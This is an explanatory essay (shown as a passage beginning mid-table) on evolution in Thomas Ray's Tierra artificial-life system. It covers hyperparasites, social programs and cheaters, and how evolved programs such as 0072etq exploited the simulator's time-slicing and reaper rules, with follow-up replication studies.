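| Immune host of the kind Ray explained | the parasite's divide instruction | 2044 and 0 | nothing |
| Hyperparasite | the hyperparasite's divide instruction | 2045 and 80 | hyperparasites |

### How much code has to change?

0080gai differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, but *Assembler source code for the ancestral creature* shows that flipping two bits could produce both features.

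The ancestor's reproduction loop ends with a jump followed by the template 0010. A mutation that flips the lowest bit of instruction 37 changes the template to 0000. The jump then goes to the creature's beginning instead of to its memory request, so the creature measures itself before every copy. The jump that leaves the copy loop has the template 0100. Flipping the lowest bit of instruction 55 changes this to 1100, and the jump then goes to the creature's own divide instruction.

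Each flip is as likely as the one that turns an ancestor's daughter into 0045aaa. The double mutant would leave four unused values on its ten-place stack with every copy, so this estimate assumes that a full stack does no harm. 0080gai would also have to tolerate some buildup on its stack, because its calls leave return addresses behind.

The self-measurement probably evolved first, because a creature with only the second change would lose track of its own address and size after one daughter, while a creature with only the self-measurement would reproduce normally, though about 3 per cent more slowly. Immune hosts of the kind Ray explained already measured themselves in this way, which makes them a plausible starting point for hyperparasites, though Ray's papers do not trace the ancestry of 0080gai.

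### Taking code and taking time

A parasite takes only information from its host, so Ray called the relationship "informational parasitism".

A hyperparasite already has all the code it needs to reproduce, but it takes the parasite's processor time. Ray treated processor time as the energy of the Tierran world, so he described hyperparasites as subverting the parasite's "energy metabolism". As a result, the parasite produces no more copies of itself after the first.

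Later versions of Tierra could record the difference between a parasite and a captured parasite. According to Ray's 1998 documentation, one mark identified a genotype that ran another creature's code while copying its own instructions, as a parasite does. A second identified a genotype that ran another creature's code while copying another creature's instructions, as a captured parasite does. A third identified a creature whose instructions were copied by another creature's processor.

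How much a hyperparasite gains from capturing a parasite depends on how the slicer allots CPU time. If all turns are equally long, a captured parasite produces hyperparasites about as fast as a hyperparasite does by itself, so one captive roughly doubles the output. Under the size-neutral rule, a 45-instruction parasite gets turns 45/80 as long as those of an 80-instruction hyperparasite, so one captive raises the output by a little over half.

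A parasite moves away from the top of the reaper's queue when its processor successfully requests memory or divides, even if the daughter is a hyperparasite. A captured parasite may therefore live longer than one that an immune host has made sterile, because the sterile one keeps producing errors.

### Why the parasites died out

Ray reported that hyperparasites drove parasites to extinction, whereas ordinary hosts and parasites had coexisted in cycles. Those cycles depended on the parasites' need for hosts.

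If hyperparasites had needed parasites, they would have declined as parasites became rare, which might have let the remaining parasites recover. But hyperparasites are "facultative", meaning they can exploit parasites without depending on them. When parasites become scarce, hyperparasites lose their extra processor time but continue to reproduce.

Ordinary hosts get no such extra time, so hyperparasites can displace them while parasites are still common. As this happens, the surviving parasites become more and more likely to find a hyperparasite's copy procedure when they search for one. In a soup where every host is a hyperparasite, a parasite can leave at most one parasite daughter. Some will leave none, because they are out of range or die too soon, so their numbers must fall. If nine in ten left a daughter, for example, about one-eighth as many would be born after twenty generations.

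Measuring itself again would help a parasite against an immune host but not against a hyperparasite. This defence works only if the instruction pointer returns to the parasite's code, and a hyperparasite never sends it back. To escape, a parasite would have to avoid the hyperparasite's copy procedure or carry its own, in which case it would no longer be a parasite.

Hyperparasites continued to dominate after the parasites had gone, although they no longer gained anything from their ability to capture processors. They may have kept this ability partly because their copy procedure, as shown in Ray's flow chart, does not save or restore registers. If a mutation removed the repeated self-measurement, the creature would have no record of its address and size after its first copy. It would have to regain the code for saving them before it could do without the repeated self-measurement.

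### The order in which they appeared

0080gai was not the first hyperparasite in the one run that Ray had analysed in detail, which lasted a billion instructions. The Ray documentation lists some of that run's main genotypes in order of appearance:

| Genotype | What it was | Its part in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0079aab | self-copying host | dominated the soup when a much shorter host evolved |
| 0069aaa | self-copying host | the first of the shorter hosts |
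| 0069aab | self-copying host | dominated for a time together with 0031aaa |
| 0031aaa | parasite | dominated for a time together with 0069aab |
| 0070aaw | hyperparasite | the first to spread; it and its relatives drove the parasites to extinction |

Hyperparasites of 61 instructions came next, including some that could reproduce only beside similar creatures.

Ray called 0069aaa a "hopeful monster", a biologist's term for an organism that differs greatly from its parent and still survives. It was ten instructions shorter than the hosts that dominated when it appeared. The system recorded its parent as 0085aal. If that record is correct, a single change removed 16 instructions, but Ray couldn't check because the parent's code had not survived.

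0070aaw was one instruction longer than 0069aab, so it did not spread by being shorter. This is consistent with Ray's explanation that hyperparasites gained from the parasites' processor time, which would have been plentiful while 0031aaa was one of the dominant genotypes in the soup.

Ray's papers and the documentation give different examples of hyperparasites, but they don't contradict each other. The papers introduce 0080gai with "e.g.", as one example. Its length makes it easy to compare with the ancestor. The documentation names the hyperparasite that spread first in a particular run.

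The two may come from different runs. In Ray's early naming scheme, labels ran in order from aaa, so 0080gai was the 4,065th genotype of its size and 0070aaw the 23rd. The collection that contained 850 genotypes of size 79 had 7,399 of size 80, enough to reach gai, but only seven of size 70, too few to reach aaw, and none of size 31. This suggests separate runs but doesn't prove it, because later versions assigned labels differently.

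The immune host in Ray's experiments, 0079aab, appears in both accounts, but the documentation's list of main genotypes for the run does not include the parasites 0045aaa and 0051aao. The parasite on that list is 0031aaa, and its host, 0069aab, evidently had no effective immunity to it. According to the documentation, 0069aaa and its relatives resulted from an optimization while 0079aab dominated. Between 0079aab and 0069aab, either the hosts lost their resistance or the parasites found a way around it, but Ray did not say which.

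## Why did programs come to depend on neighbours, and how did cheaters exploit this?

In the run that Ray analysed in detail, hyperparasites 61 instructions long dominated the soup after the parasites died out. Next came what Ray called social creatures, which were the same length but could reproduce only when similar creatures lay next to them in memory. A much shorter program, 0027aab, later spread among them by lying between two social creatures and making their processors copy it.

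### Jumping to a neighbour's tail

A hyperparasite measures itself again after every copy, so its instruction pointer has to return to the self-measurement code after each division. In 0080gai, a backward jump finds a template at the creature's own beginning. In 0061acg, the social creature that Ray described in 1991, the jump searches backward for a template at the end of the genome. The creature's own copy of that template lies ahead of the jump, so the search continues past the creature's beginning and into whatever comes before it in memory.

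Suppose creature A occupies addresses 1000 to 1060 and creature B occupies 1061 to 1121. After releasing a daughter, B's processor searches backward from the middle of B and finds the template in A's tail. The pointer moves there, runs off the end of A without executing anything important, and enters B at 1061. B's processor then measures B correctly and starts another copy.

This uses none of A's processor time. A can even be dead, as long as nothing has overwritten its code.

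If no similar creature lies before B, the jump fails or goes somewhere useless, and B's registers no longer hold its address and size. Ray wrote that such a creature "can only self-replicate when it occurs in aggregations", which may be slightly too strong. A newborn's processor starts at the beginning of its code and measures the creature without any jump, so an isolated creature should still be able to produce one daughter. It would produce no more after that, so an isolated line could not grow.

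### A template in two halves

Ray's 1998 documentation lists two social creatures that spread one after the other. The first, 0061aai, jumped to a template in a neighbour's tail, as 0061acg did. The second, 0061aab, could not find its own end without a neighbour.

0061aab searches for its end with a pattern that is only partly in its own end template. The rest is at the beginning of the next creature. Suppose, as an invented example, that the creature searches for 110, its code ends in 11, and every creature of its kind begins with 0. When two of them lie end to end, the 11 and the 0 form 110, so the search succeeds. Even one instruction between them breaks the pattern. The search then fails, or it finds the next place where two such creatures meet and gives a size that is too large.

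0061aab therefore depended on exactly the kind of merging that the ancestor's filler instruction prevented.

The 0061aai mechanism prevailed, which did not surprise Ray, because it could work with some space between neighbours, while 0061aab needed an exact fit. The pointer leaves A's tail and runs through whatever is in the gap before it reaches B. A few leftover instructions might do no harm, but a longer stretch of dead code could contain a jump that sends the pointer elsewhere. Ray did not report how large a gap the creatures could tolerate.

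Exact fits may have been fairly common in this soup. When a creature of 61 instructions dies, it leaves a space of 61 places, which a daughter of the same size fills completely. Creatures of other sizes would leave gaps. 0061aab was therefore probably less disadvantaged in a soup of equal-sized creatures than it would have been in a mixed one.

### Did social creatures save space?

Ray suggested that sociality evolved because it made smaller genomes possible. The social creatures were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates had shrunk from four instructions to three.

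Shorter templates save memory but allow fewer patterns. Four do-nothing instructions can form sixteen patterns, or eight complementary pairs, while three can form only eight patterns, or four pairs. The ancestor's twelve templates make up six pairs, so its design would have to change to use three-instruction templates. Ray thought catching one another's jumps helped the social creatures cope with this shortage and let them use some templates for two purposes.

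Going by the ancestor's listing, removing one instruction from each of its twelve templates would account for 12 of the 19 instructions by which the social creatures were shorter. It would also cut the copy loop from ten steps to nine, because the processor passes through one of these templates each time it copies an instruction. A creature of 61 instructions would then spend 544 steps in the loop for each copy, compared with the ancestor's 794. Even under the size-neutral rule, where being short brings almost no advantage by itself, it would copy about a tenth faster.

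Three instructions may also have been the shortest template length that worked. Under the sample settings in *readme.t2* (1992), part of the documentation for an early version of Tierra, any instruction that uses a template fails if the template is shorter than three instructions. The file calls this limit "a matter of taste", and the 1998 sample settings allowed templates of a single instruction.

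Ray's list of the creatures in the run, however, gives little support to the idea that sociality first spread by saving space:

| Genotype | Role in the run | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0061aag | hyperparasite that dominated when social creatures first appeared | 61 |
| 0061aai | first social creature to spread | 61 |
| 0061aab | second social creature to spread | 61 |
| 0061aaa | social creature that dominated when cheaters invaded | 61 |

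The first social creatures were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, but the hyperparasites they were competing with had already reached that length before sociality appeared.

Three-instruction templates also do not necessarily require help from a neighbour. Ray's flow chart shows that 0080gai has to find four places by template: its beginning, its end, its copy procedure and the top of its copy loop. A fifth destination, the divide instruction, shares a pair of templates with the copy procedure, so the four pairs that three-instruction templates allow would be just enough. Sociality might still have made the creatures more efficient in some other way, for instance by freeing a template for another use, but Ray did not report how many steps 0061aag and 0061aai took to make a copy.

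### Did relatedness make them cooperate?

Ray's other explanation was that hyperparasites eliminated the parasites, leaving a genetically uniform community whose members were closely related. He considered these "the conditions that support the evolution of sociality".

This resembles kin selection, the biological theory that helping relatives can spread because relatives tend to carry the same genes. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as *rb* > *c*, where *c* is what the help costs the helper, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Roughly, *r* measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helper's gene than a random member of the population. For creatures with a single copy of each gene, a simple version is:

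*r* = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Here, *p* is the share of the whole population that carries the gene, and *q* is the share among those who receive help from carriers. If 10 per cent of the population and 55 per cent of the recipients carry it, *r* is 0.5. If both shares are 90 per cent, *r* is zero, even though nearly everyone carries the gene.

A uniform soup therefore does not necessarily have high relatedness in Hamilton's sense, which requires neighbours to be more alike than creatures elsewhere in the soup. Neighbours could be more alike if daughters stayed close to their mothers, but Tierra did not generally keep them there. The 1998 software could place a daughter near her mother, but its sample settings chose a free space by how well it fitted the daughter. Ray reported neither *p* nor *q* for the social creatures, so there is no measurement of their relatedness.

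Kin selection may not be needed here. Biologists mainly use it to explain why organisms help others when doing so reduces their own reproduction, and a social creature loses almost nothing when a neighbour's pointer passes through its tail. It may even need the same template to mark its own end, which would make the help a by-product.

Uniformity could have mattered for a simpler reason. If nearly every hyperparasite in the soup already had the same template at its end, a mutant whose jump searched for that template could use almost any neighbour, even if it was the only mutant of its kind. In a more diverse soup, fewer of its neighbours would have that template at their end.

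In other runs, Ray measured uniformity with an index of genetic diversity, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the soup that each genotype occupies (Ray 1994, *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*). The index dropped sharply when a very successful new genotype drove others to extinction, but it soon recovered as that genotype's descendants diversified. The soup that produced social creatures may therefore have been uniform for only a short time by this measure. But two creatures that differ by one instruction count as different genotypes, even if they have identical tails. A more useful figure would be the share of creatures with a suitable template just before them in memory.

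Ray's two explanations are compatible. Uniformity would explain how a creature could depend on its neighbours and still reproduce, and smaller size would explain why this was an advantage. The uniformity explanation seems plausible from the code, but the size explanation fits poorly with the lengths in Ray's list.

Alternatively, dependence may have brought no advantage. If almost every neighbour had a suitable tail, losing the ability to reproduce alone would do a program little harm, and the change could spread by chance or along with a useful mutation. Ray wrote that 0061aai was the first social creature to "surge up", which sounds too fast for chance alone, but he gave no population figures. He distributed the code of both 0061aag and 0061aai. Running them against each other without mutation, as he had done with hosts of different sizes, would show whether the social creature had an advantage.

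### How a cheater captures the pointer

The cheater 0027aab is 27 instructions long. Ray also called cheaters "hyper-hyper-parasites", and his flow chart shows one between two social creatures.

Suppose A is again at 1000 to 1060, but a cheater now occupies 1061 to 1087 and B occupies 1088 to 1148. B's processor has released a daughter and must measure B again. As before, it jumps backward to the template in A's tail and runs off the end of A, but this time it enters the cheater instead of B.

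The cheater's code measures the cheater, setting bx to 1061 and cx to 27 in place of the values left over from B's last copy. The pointer then moves on to B's code but skips the part that would measure B. B's processor requests 27 places, copies the cheater into them and releases a new cheater. It then jumps back to A's tail to measure B again, but this takes it through the cheater once more, so it keeps copying the cheater for as long as the cheater stays there.

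A 1992 article in Messenger, the University of Delaware's magazine, said instead that the cheater "refused to relinquish" the pointer. Ray's flow chart and his 1994 paper, which are better evidence of how the code worked, both describe the cheater as taking control only briefly. A brief capture is enough because B's code does the copying once the registers hold the cheater's address and size.

Ray wrote that cheaters "position themselves" between social creatures, but under the sample settings the operating system decides where a daughter goes, so a cheater would often end up there by chance. When a social creature dies, it frees 61 memory locations, enough for two cheaters with seven locations left over, and the gap may well have social creatures on both sides.

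The social mechanism that prevailed also made cheating easier. 0061aai could reproduce with a gap between neighbours, and a cheater could occupy that gap. A cheater between two creatures of type 0061aab would break the template they form together, so the first creature could not find its end and could not reproduce. But the cheater would not capture that creature's pointer in the same way.

### Why the hyperparasites' defence failed

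The social creatures were also hyperparasites, so they should have been able to capture the processor of any small creature that used their copy procedure. Hyperparasites capture a processor by making it measure the hyperparasite before it makes its next copy.

A cheater sits in the pointer's path to that measurement. If the cheater's own processor runs B's copy procedure, B's code then sends the pointer back to A's tail, as it would for B's own processor. From there the pointer runs into the cheater, which again sets the registers to its own address and size. Ray did not describe this case, but it follows from his flow chart.

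Ray (1996), in *hyper-parasites*, described hyperparasites as "parallelizing themselves by stealing CPUs from parasites". Cheaters did the same with the processors of social hyperparasites.

Cheaters could gain more from each capture because they were short. With equal turns, a captured social creature could make about two cheaters in the time it would have needed to copy itself once. Under the size-neutral rule, the captured processor's turns would be about 2.3 times (61/27) as long as the cheater's own. A cheater with one captive would therefore have more than three times its normal processor time, a much larger gain than 0080gai would get from capturing 0045aaa.

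| Creature | Can it copy itself alone? | Whose code does it run? | Whose processor time does it gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite, such as 0045aaa | No | Its own and a host's copy procedure | No one else's |
| Hyperparasite, such as 0080gai | Yes | Its own | That of parasites that run its copy procedure |
| Cheater, 0027aab | Apparently not | Its own and that of a social neighbour | That of social creatures whose pointers pass through it |

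It is unclear whether the cheater, 0027aab, could reproduce alone, because Ray did not say so directly. Its length doesn't rule this out, since the smallest self-copying creature in Ray's collection, 0022aaa, had only 22 instructions. But the flow chart shows the cheater relying on a social creature's code to finish the copy, and Ray described cheaters as a new class of parasites.

### After the cheaters invaded

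Little is known about what happened next. Ray's list of the main creatures in the run ends with 0027aab, which he called the dominant cheater. He did not say how common cheaters became, whether the social creatures survived, or whether they evolved a defence.

If cheaters could not reproduce alone, they would have become less successful as social creatures grew scarce. The two populations might then have risen and fallen in cycles, as those of 0045aaa and the ancestor did. These cycles could have been more severe, because a cheater takes over the processor that its neighbour needs to copy itself, while 0045aaa leaves its host free to reproduce. In that respect, cheaters resemble the predators in the Lotka-Volterra model more closely than ordinary parasites do.

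A mutant social creature that jumped to a template at its own beginning, as 0080gai did, could also have escaped cheaters, because its pointer would no longer pass through the space where they captured it. Such a mutant could have spread quickly once cheaters were common, but Ray did not report one. He also did not report running cheaters and social creatures together in a soup without mutation, which could have shown whether they could coexist.

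## Did programs exploit the rules for sharing processor time and choosing which program dies?

At least one line of creatures gained processor time by claiming memory it did not use. Ray found one, 0072etq, at the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions in which a creature's turn was as long as the memory allocated to it. Its genome is 36 instructions long, but it requests 72 places in memory for each daughter. A creature could also have exploited the reaper's rule for choosing which creature dies, but Ray reported none that did.

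### A 36-instruction program recorded as 72

In *TIERRA*, the 1991 announcement of the program's release, Ray presented 0072etq as a new, unpublished result. The run that produced it was fifteen times as long as the one that produced the cheaters, and Ray had not examined it in detail. He had examined one creature present at the end, so it is unclear when the doubling evolved or how common it became.

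The creature calculates its size and then executes a left shift, which doubles the number in the cx register from 36 to 72. It requests that much memory, and the operating system records the daughter as a creature of size 72. Each of the daughter's turns then lasts 72 instructions instead of 36.

The doubled number would cause trouble in the ancestor's copy loop, which subtracts one from cx for each instruction copied and stops at zero. Starting from 72, it would copy the genome and then the next 36 instructions in memory. 0072etq avoids this by subtracting two for each instruction it copies. Its loop copies three instructions in each pass, and the first pass goes as follows:

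| Step | Instructions copied so far | cx |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the loop | 0 | 72 |
| Copy an instruction | 1 | 72 |
| Subtract one, three times | 1 | 69 |
| Copy an instruction | 2 | 69 |
| Subtract one | 2 | 68 |
| Copy an instruction | 3 | 68 |
| Subtract one, then flip the lowest bit | 3 | 66 |

The flip works as a sixth subtraction because cx is always odd at that point. After twelve passes, cx is zero and the creature has copied all 36 instructions. The other half of the daughter's memory keeps its previous contents.

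Ray wondered how random bit flips could have produced such code, since every part had to be in place for it to work. The doubling, at least, could have evolved in two steps. Suppose a creature of 36 instructions acquired the left shift but still subtracted one for each instruction copied. It would copy 72 instructions, and the daughter would work because the extra code lay beyond its end marker. The daughter would take about twice as many steps to copy itself, but its turns on the processor would also be about twice as long, so it would reproduce about as fast as a creature without the shift. A later change that subtracted two per instruction would halve the copying and keep the longer turns. The opposite order would fail, because a creature that subtracted two without doubling would copy only half its genome.

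The left shift may originally have helped creatures calculate their length. In another run, Ray found creatures that had no end marker. They measured the distance from their beginning to a template in the middle, then doubled this distance with a left shift to get their full length. If such a creature evolved to measure its whole length but kept the shift, it would request twice the memory it needed. Ray did not report whether 0072etq had such an ancestor.

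### What loop unrolling contributed

0072etq has a second adaptation, called loop unrolling. Each pass through the ancestor's copy loop copies one instruction, reduces the count and advances the two addresses. It also includes two steps of overhead, a test for whether the count is zero and a jump back to the start. Unrolling the loop means writing out the working steps several times, so that the program needs fewer tests and jumps. Human programmers use the same technique, though Ray thought 0072etq's version was in a style "no human would use (unless perhaps very intoxicated)". One of its instructions is a jump with no template, which does nothing useful.

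In *Artificial life*, the journalist Steven Levy (1992) treated unrolling the loop and doubling the memory as one adaptation. He wrote that unrolling the loop let the creature operate with a genome half its actual size, and he did not mention the extra processor time. Unrolling saves steps however the slicer divides time, whereas doubling the memory adds steps and helps only if the slicer gives longer turns to creatures with larger recorded sizes.

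The steps per instruction copied show how much each change contributed:

| Copy loop | Steps per instruction copied |
|---|---|
| Ancestor | 10 |
| One copy per pass, without the ancestor's four do-nothing instructions | 6 |
| Three copies per pass, without doubled memory | 5 |
| 0072etq, with the extra subtractions | 6 |
| 0072etq, allowing for twice the processor time | 3 in effect |

Each pass through 0072etq's loop takes 18 steps and copies three instructions, which is six steps per instruction. Three of the 18 steps are the extra subtractions, and without them it would take five steps per instruction. Because the creature gets twice the processor time, Ray counted its six steps as three when comparing it with other creatures.

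Removing the do-nothing instructions inside the loop saves the most steps, cutting the count from ten to six. Unrolling the loop saves only one more. The doubled memory then adds one step but has the effect of saving three, so it helped 0072etq more than the unrolling that Ray and Levy both emphasized.

Loop unrolling also evolved without doubled memory. Ray (1995), in *APPENDIX C*, listed three creatures from separate runs with a different instruction set. Their loops copied one, two and three instructions per pass. By the listings, they took 4, 3 and about 2.7 steps per instruction, compared with 8 for the ancestor written for that set.

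A program with an unrolled loop tests for zero only once per pass, so its length must bring the count in cx to zero at that test. The creature that copied two instructions per pass had 24, which is even. The one that copied three per pass had 35 and tested after the second copy, so it stopped correctly after eleven full passes and two more copies. If either had lost one instruction, cx would not have been zero at the test and the loop would have continued.

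### The 22-instruction creature

Creatures could also reproduce faster without claiming extra memory. Ray tested eight mutation rates, each half the one before, in soups that favoured small size and ran for 500 million instructions. At the two highest rates, mutations damaged genomes so frequently that the population often died out. Populations improved fastest without dying out at the third-highest rate, which caused one copying error every four generations in each line of creatures, and improved more slowly at lower rates.

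Ray repeated the run at that third rate, changing only the seed of the random number generator. The runs all eventually stopped improving, but at different program sizes, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions. He took this to mean that evolution could get stuck at a local optimum, a design that small changes do not improve even though a better one exists.

The smallest creature whose code he published, 0022abn, executes 146 instructions to make its first copy. The ancestor executes 839, or 5.75 times as many. The shorter genome of 0022abn accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and fewer steps per instruction copied account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. It marks its ends with single-instruction templates and has no separate copy procedure. When its copy loop ends, the instruction pointer returns to the start of the creature, and the creature releases the daughter and measures itself again.

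Whether 0022abn or 0072etq reproduces faster depends on the slicer. Ray distributed 0072etq's full code with the software, but his printed listing covers only instructions 12 to 34. The step total below for 0072etq is therefore an estimate from that listing, with 214 steps in the loop and about 16 elsewhere.

| Creature | Steps per later daughter | Turns needed, at 25 instructions each | Turns needed, at recorded size |
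|---|---|---|---|
| 0080aaa | 813 | 32.5 | 10.2 |
| 0022abn | 142 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| 0072etq | about 230 | about 9.2 | about 3.2 |

If every program got equal processor time, 0022abn would reproduce about 1.6 times as fast as 0072etq. If processor time were proportional to recorded size, 0072etq would reproduce about twice as fast as 0022abn, even though it executes more instructions per copy.

### What the unused memory costs

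Ray did not measure how many creatures the unused memory displaced, but the simulator's rules allow a rough estimate. A soup with room for 375 ancestors and their unfinished daughters would hold about 830 creatures of size 36 with their unfinished daughters, or about 415 of size 72, so a creature that doubles the memory it claims takes up the space of two that don't.

This does little harm to the creature itself, because the reaper kills whichever creature is at the top of its queue, regardless of whose request used up the space. In a soup of otherwise identical creatures that claimed only 36 places each, one that claimed 72 would get twice the processor time and need about a fifth more steps per copy, so it would reproduce about 1.7 times as fast. Most of the additional creatures killed would be others.

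The advantage would disappear once every creature claimed double the space. All turns would be equally long again, the soup would hold half as many creatures, and the same total processor time would produce about a sixth fewer daughters. But doubling could persist, because a mutant that went back to claiming 36 places would lose half of its turn and save only a sixth of its steps, so it would do worse than its neighbours.

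By the same arithmetic, a larger claim would do better still. If a creature with this kind of loop claimed *k* times the memory it needed and subtracted *k* for each instruction copied, its effective cost per instruction would be:

(4 + *k*) / *k*

This gives five steps when the claimed size is the true size, three when it is doubled and two when it is quadrupled. Ray reported no creature that claimed more than double its size. 0072etq doubled its claim inefficiently. It could have saved its true size on the stack before the shift and restored it after the memory request. That would have taken two steps per daughter, whereas the extra subtractions took 36.

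The unused half was not necessarily useless to other creatures. A parasite might have found a dead creature's copy procedure there and run it.

Other creatures may also have claimed spare memory. In size-neutral runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions, Ray saw creature sizes in communities stay in the eighties for at least 178 million instructions, then rise to about 400 to 800 within one or two million. When he favoured large creatures, sizes usually rose into the upper hundreds, and in one run they passed 23,000. He called these genome sizes, but he also defined a creature's size by its allocated memory and did not report how much of that memory contained working code.

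### What the reaper rewards

Under Ray's reaper rule, creatures can postpone death by successfully executing either of two instructions, mal and divide. Levy described the rule more generally, writing that successfully executing instructions could postpone death. The rule therefore favours creatures that reproduce, but it does not directly check whether the daughter contains a working program.

A single mutation in the ancestor can make it divide without copying itself in full. Instruction 53 tests whether cx is zero, and the program runs the next instruction, a jump out of the copy loop, only if it is. Flipping one bit turns the test into nop1, which does nothing, so the program leaves the loop after copying one instruction. It then restores its registers, divides and starts again.

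According to the ancestor's program listing, this mutant would attempt a division every 23 steps instead of every 813. If the operating system allowed these divisions, the mutant would move back about 70 places in the reaper queue in the time an ancestor took to move back two. That would delay its death by only about a fifth, because about 375 creatures die in a full soup in the time each ancestor takes to make one copy. The mutant would also leave no working descendants, so the behaviour could not spread.

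To spread, a creature would have to copy itself normally and also run the favoured instructions more often than it needed to. The benefit would be small. In a soup of 375 ancestors with equal turns, moving back one place in the reaper queue gives a creature time for about 813/375, or 2.2, more steps. An extra memory request takes at least two steps, because under the 1998 rules the request fails unless the creature changes the size it requests. The ancestor would therefore gain at most about 0.2 steps per extra request.

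A more efficient creature would lose from the exchange. A soup could hold about 1,360 creatures of size 22, and 0022abn needs 142 steps to produce a daughter, so one place would give it time for only a tenth of a step. This may be why such creatures did not evolve, or at least did not become common enough for Ray to notice.

The rules allow a creature to exploit the reaper by repeating mal or divide without useful copying, but neither Ray's papers and documentation nor Levy's account describes a creature that lived longer this way.

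Some highly evolved creatures kept errors that counted against them. A newborn 0022abn runs its divide instruction before it has a daughter to release, which produces one error. Ray's 35-instruction creature repeats the favoured instruction by requesting memory twice in a row, but the second request fails and is penalized instead of rewarded. These creatures came from runs in which improvement had apparently stopped, which suggests that a place or two in the queue mattered little. The evidence is limited, though, because the reaper compares creatures with their neighbours, so none falls behind if they all make the same error.

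### The limits in the later software

Ray's 1998 documentation describes six settings that affect what a creature could gain from the slicer or the reaper:

| Setting | Sample value | What it does | Reason Ray gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovPropThrDiv | 0.7 | Makes a division fail if the mother has copied too little | Without it, mutants try to release many empty cells |
| MinCellSize | 8 | Makes a division fail if the daughter is smaller than this | Without it, some mutants tend to produce many very small cells |
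| MaxMalMult | 3 | Limits a memory request to this multiple of the mother's size | Stops a mutant from requesting the whole soup and causing mass deaths |
| MalReapTol | 1 | Makes the reaper kill near the requested position when a daughter must go there | Killing by queue order alone removed more creatures than necessary |
| ReapRndProp | 0.3 | Makes the reaper choose at random from this share of the top of the queue | Controls how random death is |
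| SizDepSlice | 0 | Determines whether turns depend on size | Gives the experimenter a choice |

Ray's explanations of MovPropThrDiv and MinCellSize suggest that he added them because mutants had produced empty or tiny cells. This is the closest his documentation comes to evidence that creatures repeated the favoured instructions without useful copying. But Ray described the problem as too many cells and did not say the mutants lived longer. A mutation that broke the copy loop, like the one at instruction 53, would be enough to explain these mutants.

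He said he introduced MalReapTol to solve a problem, but the problem came from placing daughters at particular positions. He explained what the MaxMalMult limit prevented but did not say whether a mutant had ever requested the whole soup. He did not present ReapRndProp or SizDepSlice as fixes, or connect any of the six settings with 0072etq.

### Could 0072etq have reproduced under these limits?

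With MovPropThrDiv at 0.7, 0072etq should not have been able to divide. The mother and daughter are both recorded as size 72, so the mother would have had to make at least 51 copying steps, but it makes only 36, half of 72. The run that produced 0072etq must therefore have used a lower threshold, no threshold or a different form of the rule, but Ray did not report which.

The documentation describes the threshold in two ways. It first compares the number of instructions copied with the mother's size, then says that the mother must fill 70 per cent of the daughter. The first version would have stopped an ancestor from giving birth to 0045aaa, whose 45 instructions are only 56 per cent of the ancestor's 80. The second is therefore more likely to describe what the program did in runs where parasites appeared. The difference does not matter for 0072etq, which fails both tests.

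With a threshold of 0.7, a creature with 36 instructions could still claim up to 51 places and get about 40 per cent more processor time without any extra copying. Creatures could also get around the rule because, as Ray noted, it counts copying steps even if they all write to the same place. Two redundant copy instructions in 0072etq's loop would raise its count from 36 to about 60 and add only about a tenth to the loop's work. Ray did not report a creature that did this.

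MaxMalMult, which limits a mother's memory request to three times her recorded size, would not have stopped 0072etq. The first creature to double its claim would have requested only twice its own size. Its descendants already had a recorded size of 72, so each requested exactly its own size. The limit restricts how much a line can grow in one generation but not how large it can become over many.

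With SizDepSlice at its sample value of zero, a program's turn does not depend on its size, so 0072etq would have used 36 extra steps on each daughter without gaining any processor time.

The two reaper settings would have had less predictable effects. With ReapRndProp at 0.3, a creature in the lower 70 per cent of the queue is still safe, so moving back remains useful. Only a value of one, which makes every death random, would remove the benefit. MalReapTol could in principle even give creatures a new way to remove a neighbour. Some of the later instruction sets let a creature suggest where its daughter should go, and if the soup is full, the reaper then kills creatures near that place. Ray did not report that any creature exploited this.

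## Have others found the same behaviours, and how far did they depend on the design?

Ray acknowledged in his 1998 documentation that only one run, a billion instructions long, had been analysed closely enough to reveal the details of the arms race. The sequence of hyperparasites, social creatures and cheaters comes from that run. Other researchers have since rebuilt or altered Tierra, or designed similar systems. Their results support Ray's account of parasites fairly well but provide much less evidence about what came afterwards.

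### What recurred across Ray's runs

Parasites and shrinking genomes appeared in more than one run. Ray reported that parasites typically emerged within the first few million instructions. When he repeated a run under selection for small size and changed only the random seed, the creatures became much shorter each time, though they stopped shrinking at different lengths.

Some sample screens in Ray's documentation also appear to show parasites. One lists the sizes of 592 adults in a soup, of which 374 have 36 to 38 instructions and 115 have 70 to 74. Another lists genotypes of a single size, and its marks indicate that several copied their own instructions only while running another creature's code. The shorter creatures on the first screen were therefore probably parasites and the longer ones their hosts. But Ray included the screens to explain the software and did not identify the creatures.

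Hyperparasites probably evolved in at least two runs, because 0080gai and 0070aaw seem to come from different ones. The evidence that social creatures evolved in more than one run is weaker. Ray named several genotypes, but all of them have 61 instructions and may come from the same run. He named only one cheater.

One run is enough to prove that cheaters can evolve, but it gives almost no information about how often they do. If they evolve in a fraction *p* of runs, one success in a randomly chosen run is compatible with any *p* above 0.05, by the usual 5 per cent standard. Nine successes in nine runs would rule out any *p* below about 0.72, because 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. Ray may also have picked this run for analysis because it was eventful, which would make it an even poorer guide to frequency.

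In *Replaying the Tape* (1998), Taylor and Hallam ran Cosmos, Taylor's Tierra-like system, 19 times with the same ancestors and settings, changing only the random seed. Each run began with 64 programs and lasted 300,000 time slices. Some runs ended up significantly different from others, but the changes from one sample point to the next did not differ significantly between runs. They concluded that the programs evolved in the same general way in every run, and that small differences accumulated into different outcomes. They recommended at least nine runs to check whether a result depends on chance.

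They also noted that researchers working with Tierra and similar systems usually called their results typical of many runs but rarely gave details. Tierra makes such comparisons easy to set up because it can repeat a run exactly from the same seed and settings, which lets an experimenter vary the seed alone.

### Rebuilding and rerunning Tierra

Simon Fraser wrote MacTierra, a version of Tierra for Apple computers, from published descriptions and largely without knowledge of Ray's code. He called it "in some sense" an attempt to verify Ray's results. An independent program is a useful check because it is unlikely to contain the same programming errors. But in his introduction to MacTierra, he warned that the system's long-term behaviour seemed sensitive to implementation details, and that his version probably did not replicate the original results exactly.

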